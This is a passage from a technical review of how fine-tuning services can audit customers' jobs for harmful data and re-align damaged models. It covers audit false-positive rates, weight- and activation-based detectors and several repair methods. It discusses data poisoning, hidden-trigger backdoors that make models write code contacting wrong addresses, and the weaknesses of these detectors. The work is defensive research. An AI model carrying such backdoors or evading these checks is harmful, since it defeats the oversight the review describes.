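The 1% false positive rate comes from one false positive in 100 audits. Even if those audits were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.03% to 5.4%. They were not independent, because the same five jobs were each audited 20 times. Repeating an audit shows how much the agent's score varies for one job, but gives little evidence of how the agent would treat another kind of job, such as a toxicology tutor or a crime-fiction assistant.

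The same caution applies to the pooled audits, because even if their true false positive rate were 3%, 100 independent audits would produce no false positives about 5% of the time.

### Why most flags would be wrong

The share of flags that are correct depends on how common harmful jobs are. If π is the share of jobs that are malicious, TPR the share of those that the agent catches, and FPR the false positive rate, then

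share of flags that are correct = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

Suppose a provider receives 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are malicious (no provider publishes the real number). At the reported rates, the agent would catch about 56 malicious jobs and miss 44. It would also flag 1% of the 99,900 harmless jobs, or 999, so about 5% of its roughly 1,055 flags would be correct.

This result depends heavily on the false positive rate, and the 1% estimate is uncertain. At 5.4%, only about 1% of the flags would be correct, while at 0.03%, about two-thirds would be. For half of the flags to be correct, the rate would have to be about 0.056%, or one harmless job in 1,800. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was that low, a provider would need to run about 5,300 audits of harmless jobs, ideally all different, without a false positive.

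An audit like this is therefore a poor basis for banning customers automatically, but it could be a good way to choose jobs for human review. About one in 19 flagged jobs is malicious, compared with one in 1,000 overall. If each review took an hour, the 1,055 flagged jobs would keep one person busy for about half a year. The agent's report makes reviewing easier because it lists the requests that produced harmful responses, so a reviewer can send them again.

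Cost is a smaller obstacle. An audit using only the data and questions cost about $1 and took several minutes, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. Auditing all 100,000 jobs that way would cost about $100,000, though using the full set of tools would cost more. Pooled audits would cost at least ten times as much. A provider could save money by auditing every job once and running pooled audits only on the flagged jobs, which would add about $10,500 in this example. The pooled audits could remove some false positives but could not recover anything the single audits had missed. Cost matters more for very small jobs, where an audit can cost several times as much as the training.

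Scores also vary between repeated audits of the same job. If customers could resubmit a flagged job unchanged, it would often pass a second audit, so the provider needs to keep the first result and count repeated flags against the account.

### Jobs that weaken safety by accident

Some of the false positives may not be mistakes. Egler and colleagues label a job by the purpose of its data, but ordinary data can weaken a model's safety without anyone intending it. They say the audit should not disrupt legitimate customers unless their fine-tuning is unintentionally harmful. Yet in their test, they count a high score for any of the five jobs labelled harmless as a false positive, whatever the training did to the model.

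The agent's reports include several such cases:

- The model trained on Kashmiri text tried to answer dangerous requests in Kashmiri, though its answers were mostly gibberish. The agent gave it a 4.
- The model trained on protein data answered some questions about biological weapons that the original model had refused, if they resembled its training task. The agent gave it a 6.
- The model trained on insecure code for teaching also wrote insecure code for people who had not asked for it. It too got a 6.

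In another report, the harmful subliminal learning job also scored 6, so no threshold could have separated that audit from those of the two harmless jobs with the same score.

Small changes in safety are also hard to tell from chance. In one audit, the model trained on Alpaca gave harmful responses to 7.3% of the benchmark's 330 questions, up from 5.3% before fine-tuning, a difference of only about one standard error. Choices such as the random seed and the number of epochs may also shift the result. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* uses 150 fine-tuned checkpoints to examine how repeatable such measurements are. A capable enough auditor can get a harmful response out of almost any model, so a single harmful response is weak evidence that fine-tuning caused it.

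A customer reports this inconsistency in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's forum. According to the post, a model trained to plan data analysis failed OpenAI's safety tests, although an earlier model trained on the same data with the same settings had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again.

A provider could avoid part of the labelling problem by asking for two scores: how likely it is that someone designed the data to do harm, and how much less safe the model has become. A high first score could justify reviewing the account. A high second score with a low first one would justify holding the model back or repairing it, without accusing the customer. Researchers would also need two sets of labels, and the second would have to come from careful measurements of each model rather than from the dataset's name.

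### Reading the change in the model itself

An agent can test only behaviour it thinks to test. Several methods from 2026 look for signs of harmful training in the model's internal activity or weights, where the effects may be visible without a prompt that triggers the behaviour.

*CANARY* runs the original and the fine-tuned model on 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts and subtracts one set of hidden states from the other. It passes the difference through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into separate features, and discards the features associated with writing style. The score for a prompt is the squared length of what remains. With a Qwen model of 0.5 billion weights, the AUC was 1.000 even when only 1% of the training data was harmful medical advice. The AUC fell to between 0.82 and 0.86 when the training used LoRA with rank 4. This is a serious weakness because the method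 is meant for fine-tuning services, and many of them use LoRA.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, use only the weights. Their method is also called TRACE, but it has nothing to do with the comparison of guard models. The provider first trains some reference copies of its model on harmful answers, some on refusals, and some on ordinary chat, maths and code. Let μ_C be the average change in the weights from harmful training, and μ_N the average from the other two kinds, with equal weight for each. For a customer's model whose weights have changed by Δ, the method finds the non-negative numbers a and b that give the best fit to

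Δ ≈ aμ_C + bμ_N,

and the score is

s = a / (a + b).

For example, if a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, the score is 0.25. The score rises steadily with the harmful share of the training data, but a score of 0.25 does not mean that 25% of the data was harmful. In four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the rank correlation between the score and the harmful share was at least 0.986.

The score responds to harmful answers in the training data rather than to harmful requests. Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same harmful requests, one with harmful answers and the other with refusals, and the score told them apart with an AUC of 0.988. Across all four of their main tests, its AUC ranged from 0.911 to 1.000, compared with 0.66 to 0.73 for CANARY. However, they ran CANARY on models trained with LoRA, and CANARY had already done worse on such models in its own tests, so the comparison may understate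 how well it works on fully fine-tuned models.

A provider could use this method with little compute. It needs about four to eight reference models of each kind for every base model, and after that each audit is a short calculation that never runs the customer's model. But it would probably miss accidental damage, because its definition of harmless training includes ordinary chat, maths and code. It also failed on models with hidden triggers, which usually got lower scores than clean ones. The AUC was 0.232, which is worse than guessing. Adding reference models with the same kind of trigger raised it to 0.721, so the provider has to know roughly what kind of trigger to look for.

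*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) focuses on hidden triggers. A script lists on one page the words that the change in weights affects most. A language model then reads this page and a short brief on the purpose of the fine-tuning. The hidden behaviour made the fine-tuned model write code that contacted the wrong web address. The language model reading the page flagged 40 of 47 models with this behaviour and seven of 320 clean ones (2.2%).

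Each of the 320 clean models had its own data and random seed, so this false positive rate (95% interval roughly 1% to 4.5%) is much better supported than the agent's 1%. But all 320 were small models trained for the same kind of coding task. At these rates, fewer than 4% of the flags in the example of 100,000 jobs would be correct.

With LoRA, the method caught none of the 48 models with the hidden behaviour. Comparing the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models on six example tasks caught 41 of them. Bulut also could not show that the language model was better than a simple script reading the same page.

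The brief is a useful idea for job audits in general. When the brief described the change of address as intended, the reader flagged only one of the 47 models. A provider could use a similar statement of purpose to judge whether a toxicology dataset makes sense for a particular customer. Bulut assumes that the brief is true, which is reasonable for a company checking a model it ordered from a supplier, but in a fine-tuning service the attacker may be the one writing the brief.

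Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared methods based on weights, internal activity and outputs on the same Qwen models with hidden triggers. They scored each method by how high it ranked a word describing the hidden behaviour. The best weight-based method put such a word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Another method, *Diff Mining* (2026), looks for words that fine-tuning has made more likely in ordinary text. It did as well as any method on the unmodified models, but no method remained effective against every attempt to hide the behaviour. An auditor would find the task harder than these rankings suggest, because the researchers knew which word to look for.

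They also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections also appeared in the controls. In one, a method ranked the trigger near the top whether or not it changed the model's behaviour. A provider that compared each customer's model only with the original could mistake the effects of ordinary fine-tuning for an attack. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, similarly advises treating features that seem to exist only in the fine-tuned model as hypotheses to test.

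Test models can also make detection look too easy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that an agent with access to differences in internal activity could identify the purpose of fine-tuning across 33 test models, but notes that training on one narrow subject leaves much stronger traces than training on a realistic mixture would. Bao and colleagues partly addressed this problem by testing their method on models trained with 10,000 varied examples. Its scores still closely tracked the share of harmful data in both Llama and Qwen.

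## How does re-alignment after fine-tuning work, and how much safety does it restore?

A provider can re-align a fine-tuned model by training it further or by editing its weights. In tests on models with up to 9 billion weights, the better methods removed most of the harmful responses that fine-tuning had introduced, usually lowering task accuracy by no more than two or three points. These methods don't require knowing which training examples did the damage, so they could undo some of the harm from examples that a data filter misses. However, Safe LoRA, which several teams use as a baseline, removed nearly all harmful responses in one test but few in two others, and further safety training has sometimes left a model less safe than before.

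### Training the model again on safe responses

The most direct repair is more safety training. The provider collects harmful requests x, pairs each with a safe response y₊, and trains the damaged model to imitate those responses, with the same loss as in the customer's fine-tuning. Preference methods also use a harmful response y₋ to each request. One of them, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

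−log σ( β log[p(y₊ | x) / p₀(y₊ | x)] − β log[p(y₋ | x) / p₀(y₋ | x)] ),

where p is the probability the model gives a response, p₀ is that probability before the repair began, β controls the strength of the preference, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the safe response while halving that of the harmful one, the loss falls to about 0.22. DPO therefore rewards the model for preferring the safe response, whereas imitation rewards it for reproducing the exact words. A related method, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), does both. It adds the imitation loss to a penalty that shrinks as the odds of the safe response, p/(1 − p), rise relative to those of the harmful one.

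*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO and ORPO with four supervised methods: LoRA, two of its variants (QLoRA and AdaLoRA), and IA3, which only rescales some of the signals inside the model. The researchers damaged Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B with each of the six methods, then tried to repair each damaged model with each of the six. The main repair data was 950 examples from the public safe-rlhf dataset, covering 19 kinds of harm. They measured safety by asking each model 1,900 harmful questions and having three classifiers vote on the responses. The majority verdict agreed with human labels on 84% of a sample of 200.

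The original Llama gave unsafe responses to 35% of the questions. Damaging it with LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA or ORPO raised this to between 68% and 76%. DPO was the best repair method overall, but not for models damaged with LoRA or QLoRA, which matters to any service that uses LoRA. DPO also took the longest to run and noticeably lowered Llama's average score on four general tests of knowledge, maths, reading and common sense. Gemma's scores hardly changed.

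Zhang and colleagues suggest that training a model to imitate safe responses makes it copy their surface wording, while DPO's comparisons teach it a preference that carries over to new requests. This is plausible, but their evidence from inside the models is about how fine-tuning damages safety, not how re-alignment restores it.

The choice of repair data mattered at least as much as the choice of method. A second run used 500 examples from another public dataset, hh-rlhf, covering ten kinds of harm. The four supervised methods then lowered the unsafe rate by no more than 20 percentage points on the Llama models damaged with LoRA, QLoRA or AdaLoRA, which left those models well above the original 35%. Repairing one model with LoRA also cut its average score on the general tests from 77.5 to 55.8. Part of that drop may reflect a failure to give answers in the required format, which had also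 happened when LoRA was used to damage models. The kinds of request that still drew unsafe answers depended much more on the repair dataset than on the training method or the base model.

### When repair makes a model less safe

Gemma was much harder to damage than Llama. Its unsafe rate started at 2%, and the four supervised methods raised it to 11% at most. Only ORPO damaged it badly, raising the rate to 80%. When Zhang and colleagues tried to repair the Gemma models that were still mostly safe, LoRA, QLoRA and ORPO made them less safe. Repair also sometimes raised the unsafe rate of the less damaged Llama models, which had been trained with IA3 (52% unsafe) or DPO (41%).

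In both cases, repair did harm where there was less damage to repair. The Llama cases still have no tested explanation. One possibility is that repair, which is itself fine-tuning on a small dataset, can displace better safety training than the repair data provides. Gemma's developers presumably used far more than 950 examples.

A provider should therefore not repair every model routinely. It could repair only those that fail the safety test after training, then retest them. It would also need to keep the unrepaired version in case the repair makes the model worse.

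The team also ran five rounds of damage and repair on the same Llama model, using ORPO for both. Each new round of damage had somewhat less effect, but each repair also restored less safety, and the model's general ability declined modestly. When hh-rlhf was the repair data, the first repair lowered the unsafe rate only from 74% to 63%. After further rounds, the rate settled at about 77%, and neither damage nor repair changed it much.

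In another version, they repaired the model with the very dataset that had damaged it, swapping the preferred and rejected responses. This worked better than either public dataset, but it did not reverse the damage exactly, and the unsafe rate after repair still crept up from round to round. The way the weights add up helps explain this. If A₁ is the change from the damage and A₂ the change from the repair, the final weights are

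θ = θ₀ + A₁ + A₂.

The repair leaves the first change, A₁, in place and trains a second, A₂, on top of it. The loss does not require A₂ to equal −A₁, so some of both changes remains when the next round begins. A provider that lets customers fine-tune a model several times could avoid this build-up by starting from its original weights each time, but it would have to repeat the customer's earlier training.

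### Adding a safety vector

Other methods edit the weights directly and need little or no training for each customer. The simplest comes from Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, and is called RESTA. The provider subtracts the weights of an unaligned model from those of the aligned one to get a safety vector,

v = θ_aligned − θ_unaligned,

and adds a multiple of it to the customer's fine-tuned weights:

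θ_repaired = θ_tuned + γv.

The researchers made the unaligned model by fine-tuning the aligned one on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. A provider would have to do this only once for each base model and type of fine-tuning, and could reuse the vector for every customer.

A model with only two weights shows how this works. Suppose the first weight controls safety and the second controls the customer's task. The aligned weights are (2, 1) and the unaligned weights (1, 1), so the safety vector is

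v = (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0).

Fine-tuning has moved the model to (1.2, 1.8). It now does the task better, but its safety weight has dropped from 2 to 1.2. Adding 0.6 of the safety vector gives

(1.2, 1.8) + 0.6 × (1, 0) = (1.8, 1.8).

This restores most of the safety and leaves the task weight unchanged. A γ of 0.8 would have restored the safety weight fully, but in a real model the provider does not know how far fine-tuning has moved the weights against v, so it has to choose γ by testing.

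The repair is free in this example only because the safety vector has no component along the task weight. Suppose the unaligned weights were (1, 1.5) instead, because training on harmful answers had also changed the weight that the task uses. The safety vector would then be (1, −0.5), and the same repair would give

(1.2, 1.8) + 0.6 × (1, −0.5) = (1.8, 1.5).

Safety recovers just as much, but the task weight falls from 1.8 to 1.5. Fine-tuning had raised it by 0.8, so the repair undoes more than a third of that gain.

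Bhardwaj and colleagues tested RESTA on Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning it on ordinary data (instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, plus code and school maths). RESTA cut the average share of harmful responses on three existing safety tests from 18.6% to 5.1% after LoRA and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning, which were good results for early 2024. To reach 5.1%, they also deleted a random 30% of the customer's changes to the weights and scaled up the rest to compensate. Without that step, the rate was about 6.2%. On a new test of 550 questions, RESTA cut the rate after LoRA from 33.6% to 12.2%, still well above the original model's 2.2%. With LoRA, task scores fell by a relative 2.4% on average. Maths accuracy did not change, while coding accuracy fell from 15.9% to 14.6%.

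In later tests on other models, RESTA reduced task accuracy much more. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, applied it to TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights. Full fine-tuning had raised the model's maths accuracy from 1.3% to 15.1%, and RESTA brought it back down to 2.9%. For a WizardLM model with 7 billion weights, LoRA had raised maths accuracy from 8.7% to 10.3%, and RESTA cut it to 7.1%, lower than before the customer's training. These losses look like the result of overlap between the safety vector and the task, as in the second example. The amount of overlap evidently varies from model to model, so a provider would need to measure the loss of accuracy on its own models rather than rely on the Llama-2 figures.

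### Keeping only part of the customer's update

A provider can also start from the aligned model and put back only some of the changes that fine-tuning made. Let Δ = θ_tuned − θ_aligned be the customer's update. Safe LoRA projects the update to each layer it corrects onto a subspace derived from the difference between aligned and unaligned weights. If P is the matrix that does the projecting, the repaired weights are

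θ_repaired = θ_aligned + PΔ.

The projection discards the part of the update outside the subspace, and this can include much of what the model learned about the task.

SOMF (subspace-oriented model fusion), the method that Yi and colleagues proposed as an alternative to RESTA, decides weight by weight. For a single fine-tuned model, it computes

θ_repaired = θ_aligned + λ(m ⊙ Δ),

where λ scales the update, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and m is a mask. In the binary version each entry of m is 0 or 1. A 0 returns that weight to its aligned value, and a 1 keeps the customer's change. In the two-weight example, Δ is (−0.8, 0.8), so with λ = 1 the mask (0, 1) would give (2, 1.8), which is full safety with the full task gain. Finding a good mask for billions of weights takes training. SOMF treats each entry as a probability and adjusts it with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe responses,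 leaving the underlying weights alone.

The researchers scored safety by asking GPT-3.5 to compare each response with one from an unaligned model, so the scores are not percentages of harmful responses. Averaged across five tasks, fine-tuning WizardLM with LoRA lowered the safety score from 76.2 to 37.2 on one set of questions, and SOMF with a binary mask raised it to 77.1. On a second set, fine-tuning lowered the score from 52.8 to 8.4, and SOMF raised it only to 33.7. Maths accuracy, which RESTA had reduced, stayed at about 10% with SOMF, but coding accuracy fell from 12.8% to 11.7%.

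Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, choose the mask with a rule instead of training it. Their method is called IRR, for identify, remove and recalibrate. It first looks for changes that go against the safety vector, meaning weights for which

Δᵢ·vᵢ ≤ 0.

Many of these changes are harmless, so IRR ranks them by how much the aligned model's refusals depend on each weight. The measure is an estimate of the Fisher information,

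Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(refusal | harmful request) / ∂θᵢ)².

A large Fᵢ means that a small change in the weight strongly affects the probability of a refusal. IRR undoes the changes with the highest Fᵢ. It then uses the curvature of the loss to work out which of the weights it has kept can compensate for the changes it removed, and adjusts those weights slightly. The provider can calculate F once on the original model and use it for every customer.

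Wu and colleagues compared IRR with the earlier methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat after full fine-tuning on school maths or code. The table gives the share of harmful responses, averaged over three safety tests, and accuracy on the customer's task.

| Repair | Maths: harmful responses | Maths: accuracy | Code: harmful responses | Code: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.9% | 43.1% | 30.0% | 19.0% |
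| Safe LoRA | 0.1% | 22.6% | 0.2% | 11.9% |
| RESTA | 0.7% | 41.9% | 1.2% | 14.9% |
| IRR | 0.4% | 42.9% | 1.0% | 19.0% |

All three methods nearly eliminated harmful responses to plain requests, but they differed in how much task accuracy they kept. IRR kept almost all of it, while RESTA lost about a fifth of it on code. Prompts written to get around refusals were harder to defend against. After the maths training, 65% of the responses to them were harmful. IRR reduced this to 20% and RESTA to 23%, compared with 17% for the original model. After fine-tuning on Chinese instructions, RESTA did better than IRR on these prompts, although it lost nearly four points of accuracy and IRR lost none.

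When Wu and colleagues removed randomly chosen changes instead, or ranked them by F without checking their direction, the model usually lost much more task performance for the same gain in safety. Leaving out the final adjustment made a smaller difference, so most of IRR's advantage seems to come from choosing carefully which changes to remove.

With these settings, Safe LoRA's projection seems to have achieved the near-perfect safety in the table by undoing nearly all of the customer's training. The repaired model scored almost exactly the same on the maths and coding tests as the unmodified Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Bhardwaj and colleagues had measured at 22.7% and 11.6% respectively. A provider could therefore achieve the same result by returning the original model.

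With other settings, Safe LoRA restored too little safety. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B on film-review labels mixed with different amounts of harmful data, and found that Safe LoRA lowered the average harmful score only from 61.1% to 53.1%. It also did little in the tests of GradShield. On school maths, the harmful score fell only from 53.2% to 45.0%, while accuracy dropped from 51.0% to 27.2%. These comparisons all come from teams presenting a rival method, who had little reason to look for Safe LoRA's best settings. Still, a provider would need settings that work across many customers' tasks, and none of these tests suggests that such settings are easy to find.

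### Deleting or replacing harmful weights

Instead of cutting back the update, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, delete weights from the fine-tuned model. They run it on a set of harmful requests and answers and give weight j the score

hⱼ = average of |wⱼ|·‖Xⱼ‖,

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the size of the input that the weight multiplies. A weight of −0.5 with an input of size 4 scores 2, while a weight of 1.5 with an input of size 1 scores only 1.5, so the smaller weight counts as more important here. Antidote sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, on the theory that these matter most for producing harmful text. The method does not depend on how the customer's training went, and took only about two minutes on an H100 processor.

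Antidote leaves most of the harm in place. In tests on Llama2-7B, fine-tuned to label film reviews using data with between 0% and 50% harmful examples, it reduced the average harmful score from 73.5% to 60.9%, while task accuracy fell from 95.0% to 93.1%. When the data contained no harmful examples, the score was 52.3% without Antidote and 52.9% with it, so the method did not reduce the harm that remained after ordinary fine-tuning. On school maths with 20% harmful data, the harmful score fell from 77.8% to 65.3% and accuracy from 21.9% to 16.1%.

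Removing more weights doesn't solve the problem. On the film-review task, removing 5% of the weights gave a harmful score of 68.7% and an accuracy of 94.5%. Removing 25% lowered the harmful score to 57.0%, but accuracy fell to 80.1%.

Another test casts doubt on whether Antidote finds weights specific to harmful behaviour. Huang and colleagues calculated the weights' scores from harmless data instead of harmful data and deleted the highest-scoring ones. The average harmful score was 68.5%, compared with 67.4% when they used harmful data. If the method worked as intended, the choice of data should have mattered much more. Antidote may mostly be deleting weights that the model uses for everything.

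NLSR (neuron-level safety realignment) replaces weights instead of deleting them. It needs a source of good replacements, so it first builds a reference model that is safer than the aligned one. Yi and colleagues take a model trained to imitate safe responses (W_imitation) and a safer version with further preference training (W_preference), and continue in the same direction:

W_reference = W_preference + β(W_preference − W_imitation).

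The researchers use β = 0.9. If preference training had raised a weight from 1.0 to 1.2, that weight in the reference model would be 1.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.38. The change made by preference training is again a safety vector, but here they add it to the provider's model rather than the customer's.

NLSR then finds the parts of each layer that contribute most to safe responses and compares them between the reference model and the customer's model, using cosine similarity. In layers with low similarity, it usually copies the safety-related weights from the reference model. It leaves the customer's other weights unchanged.

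NLSR lowered the average harmful score on the film-review task from 61.1% to 22.8%, compared with 53.1% for Safe LoRA, with no loss of accuracy. On school maths, the score fell from 53.2% to 15.4% and accuracy rose from 51.0% to 55.6%. A control experiment supports choosing particular weights. With 5% harmful data in the film-review file, copying over randomly chosen weights reduced the harmful score from 56.6% to 46.1%, while NLSR's selection reduced it to 20.4%.

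NLSR depends heavily on the model's original safety training. When Yi and colleagues started from a model that had learned safety only by imitation, the harmful score fell from 53.3% to just 46.6%. When they started from models trained with four different preference methods, the final score was between 17.0% and 31.9%. A commercial provider's model probably has stronger safety training than the 2,000 preference pairs used here provide, but the provider would need to have kept the intermediate versions of its model to build the reference this way.

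### Restoring safety while compressing the model

Before deploying a model, providers often quantize it, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory and runs faster. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this step to repair the model as well. Quantization rounds numbers to a coarse grid, and the provider can choose how to scale the numbers before rounding and where to cut off extreme values. These settings are ordinarily chosen to keep the compressed model's behaviour as close as possible to the full model's. Q-realign also chooses them to make harmful requests look different from ordinary ones inside the model.

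The method builds on a measurement of what fine-tuning does to a model's internal activity. In the aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful and ordinary requests produced clearly separate patterns in the middle and later layers. Fine-tuning blurred the separation, and blurred it more when the data contained more harmful examples. Tan and colleagues therefore train a simple linear classifier on each layer of the aligned model, with weights a and a constant b, to tell the two kinds of request apart. They then quantize the customer's model layer by layer. If h is the layer's normal activity, ĥ the activity after quantization, and W and Ŵ the weights before and after, the loss for an ordinary request is

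‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖²,

and the loss for a harmful request is

λ log(1 + exp(−(a·ĥ + b))).

The first term keeps the layer's output close to the original, which protects the customer's task. The second is small when the classifier clearly recognises the request as harmful. Leaving out λ, a classifier score of −2 adds about 2.13 to the loss and a score of +2 adds only about 0.13, so the quantizer can lower the loss substantially by moving harmful requests back to the side where the aligned model had them.

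Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca's general instructions mixed with harmful data, which made up 0% to 20% of the total. The average harmful score was 37.3% without a defence, 30.5% with Safe LoRA and 7.6% with Q-realign. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test was 47.9% without a defence and 47.2% with Q-realign. With 20% harmful data, Q-realign reduced the harmful score from 51.0% to 11.0%. With no harmful data, it reduced the score from 3.1% to 0.8%, so it did not make a mostly safe model more harmful, unlike some of the further training in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

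The method also worked on two other models, both trained with 10% harmful data. It lowered the harmful score from 67.1% to 4.0% for Gemma2-9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, while accuracy fell by 2.3 and 1.5 points respectively. The weakest result was on labelling film reviews, where Llama's harmful score fell from 56.5% to 12.7%.

Repairing a 7-billion-weight model took about 40 minutes on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for gaming PCs. The repair does not take longer if the customer trained the model for longer, and the provider can train the classifiers once for each base model. The method needs examples of harmful requests but no safe answers to them. The team tested no model larger than 9 billion weights, though they estimate that a 30-billion-weight model would fit on the same card.

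The cost could still be higher for some services than these figures suggest, because Q-realign produces a separate compressed model for each customer. A provider that runs one shared base model and adds each customer's small LoRA matrices when a request comes in would have to give up the savings from sharing, or find a way to apply the same repair to the matrices alone.

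## What would re-alignment have to cover to make up for missed data?

Re-alignment can make up for missed data only if it repairs damage whose cause the provider has not found. Some recent methods do this well in small models that have stopped refusing harmful requests. The evidence is weaker for harmful knowledge and hidden triggers, and there is almost none for models trained by reinforcement learning. If a test missed the damage before the repair, passing it afterwards does not show that the damage is gone.

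A repair step that compensated for a leaky filter would have to:

- work without knowing which examples did the damage
- restore refusals and deal with any harmful knowledge or skills the model gained
- reach behaviour behind hidden triggers
- keep the customer's task performance
- leave healthy models unharmed
- cost little enough to run on every job
- work after preference training and reinforcement learning.

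### Damage from an unknown source

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out that a provider may notice a loss of safety without knowing which examples caused it or how they changed the model. Most repair methods do not need this information, so Huang and colleagues, in their survey, expect these methods to work on damage from both harmful and ordinary data.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of this in *Safety at One Shot*. They repaired each damaged model by training it for ten epochs on a single example, a question about bypassing security checks followed by a refusal. The table gives attack success rates before and after the repair.

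| Customer's data | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| Openly harmful | 95.5% → 0.0% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 98.8% → 10.0% |
| Identity-shift | 84.5% → 0.0% | 81.8% → 15.5% | 90.3% → 9.7% |
| Hidden trigger, used in the test | 92.7% → 0.0% | 82.4% → 18.2% | 92.7% → 10.6% |
| Chat summaries | 30.9% → 0.0% | 45.2% → 18.5% | 33.9% → 10.3% |
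| Chat summaries with 100 harmful examples | 99.1% → 0.0% | 98.5% → 17.0% | 99.1% → 10.6% |

Every repaired model was at least as safe as the original on this measure. The researchers explain this by the shape of the gradient, which they break down into separate directions with sizes σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. The share of the gradient in the top k directions is

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

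For Llama 3.1, the top 20 directions account for 92%. They also overlap strongly with the main directions of the average gradient over 256 refusals, so training on one refusal changes the weights in much the same way as training on many would.

The choice of example still matters. On a damaged Llama-2 model with an attack success rate of 95.2%, general refusals cut the rate to 0.3% or less, but a refusal about malware left it at 16.4%. These results are much better than those in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, where repair with 950 examples sometimes made a model less safe. Other teams need to reproduce the better results before a provider relies on them.

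Some repair tests are easier than repairing a model after a real attack would be. In Huang and colleagues' tests of Antidote, the harmful examples used for the repair differed from those used for the attack, but both sets came from the same public collection. A real attacker's data may look much less like the provider's.

### Which repairs have faced which attacks

In their survey, Huang and colleagues list the kinds of attack each defence was tested against. They decline to rank the defences, partly because some were tested only with harmful data and others only with ordinary data.

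The table below lists the survey's entries for seven repair methods, updated with later results, and three methods from 2026. Three of the seven have not come up earlier in this report. Security vectors absorb harmful changes during fine-tuning and are switched off afterwards. LAT trains the model while disturbing its internal activity. SafetyLock adjusts the output of selected attention heads, which are components of each layer.

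"Tested" means only that a study tried the combination. "Failed" means in at least one test the repair removed less than half of the harmful responses and left the model less safe than before fine-tuning. "Untested" means neither the survey nor the main experiments in the later papers include the combination. The survey has no category for hidden triggers, so its methods are marked "not listed" in that column.

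| Repair | Openly harmful data | Identity-shift data | Ordinary data | Hidden trigger | Preference training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security vectors | Tested | Tested | Untested | Not listed | Untested |
| RESTA | Untested | Untested | Tested | Not listed | Untested |
| LAT | Tested | Untested | Untested | Not listed | Untested |
| SOMF | Untested | Untested | Tested | Not listed | Untested |
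| Safe LoRA | Failed | Failed | Tested, but undid the task training | Not listed | Untested |
| Antidote | Failed | Untested | Failed | Not listed | Untested |
| SafetyLock | Tested | Tested | Tested | Not listed | Untested |
| Q-realign | Tested | Untested | Tested | Untested | Untested |
| Further safety training | Tested, sometimes failed | Untested | Untested | Tested, sometimes failed | Tested, sometimes failed |
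| One safety example | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested | Untested |

Only one row has a result for preference training, and it comes from Zhang and colleagues' comparison of six training methods. The survey calls defences for preference training "under-explored".

None of the ten methods has reportedly been tested on a model fine-tuned with reinforcement learning, although the survey lists two studies in which such training weakened safety, and AWS and Google both sell it. Data screening may also find no harmful answers in the customer's file, because the customer typically supplies only tasks and a way to score answers, and the model writes the answers during training. Methods that edit weights could in principle work after reinforcement fine-tuning, since they don't depend on how the weights changed, but a provider would have to test this on its own models.

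### Lost refusals and gained abilities

Training on refusals can restore the safety training that a model has forgotten, but harmful fine-tuning also revives harmful knowledge, according to Huang and colleagues. A prompt that gets around the restored refusals, or another round of fine-tuning, may still elicit that knowledge.

How much missed data matters depends on what the model learned from it. The survey cites one study in which harmful fine-tuning only slightly increased the biological and cybersecurity risk of a leading open model. For most fine-tuning jobs, restoring refusals probably fixes most of the problem. But a customer with specialised dangerous data could increase the risk more, and an attack success rate would not measure that increase.

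Unlearning methods try to remove the harmful material from the model. One of them, negative preference optimisation (NPO), keeps only the half of direct preference optimisation (DPO) that penalises unwanted responses. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that runs many repair methods under one set of tests. It reports that NPO raised the average refusal rate from 13.6% to 99.1% in a Llama 3.2 3B model that had lost most of its refusals after training on code.

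However, unlearning needs examples of what to forget, so someone must be able to specify the harm. That conflicts with the first requirement, that repair should work when the cause is unknown. Seth and colleagues also warn that these methods may suppress harmful abilities instead of erasing them, because earlier researchers recovered unlearned behaviour with light fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can also do harm without weakening a model's refusals or teaching it dangerous knowledge. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions and then repaired it.

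| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refused general harmful requests | 91.5% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
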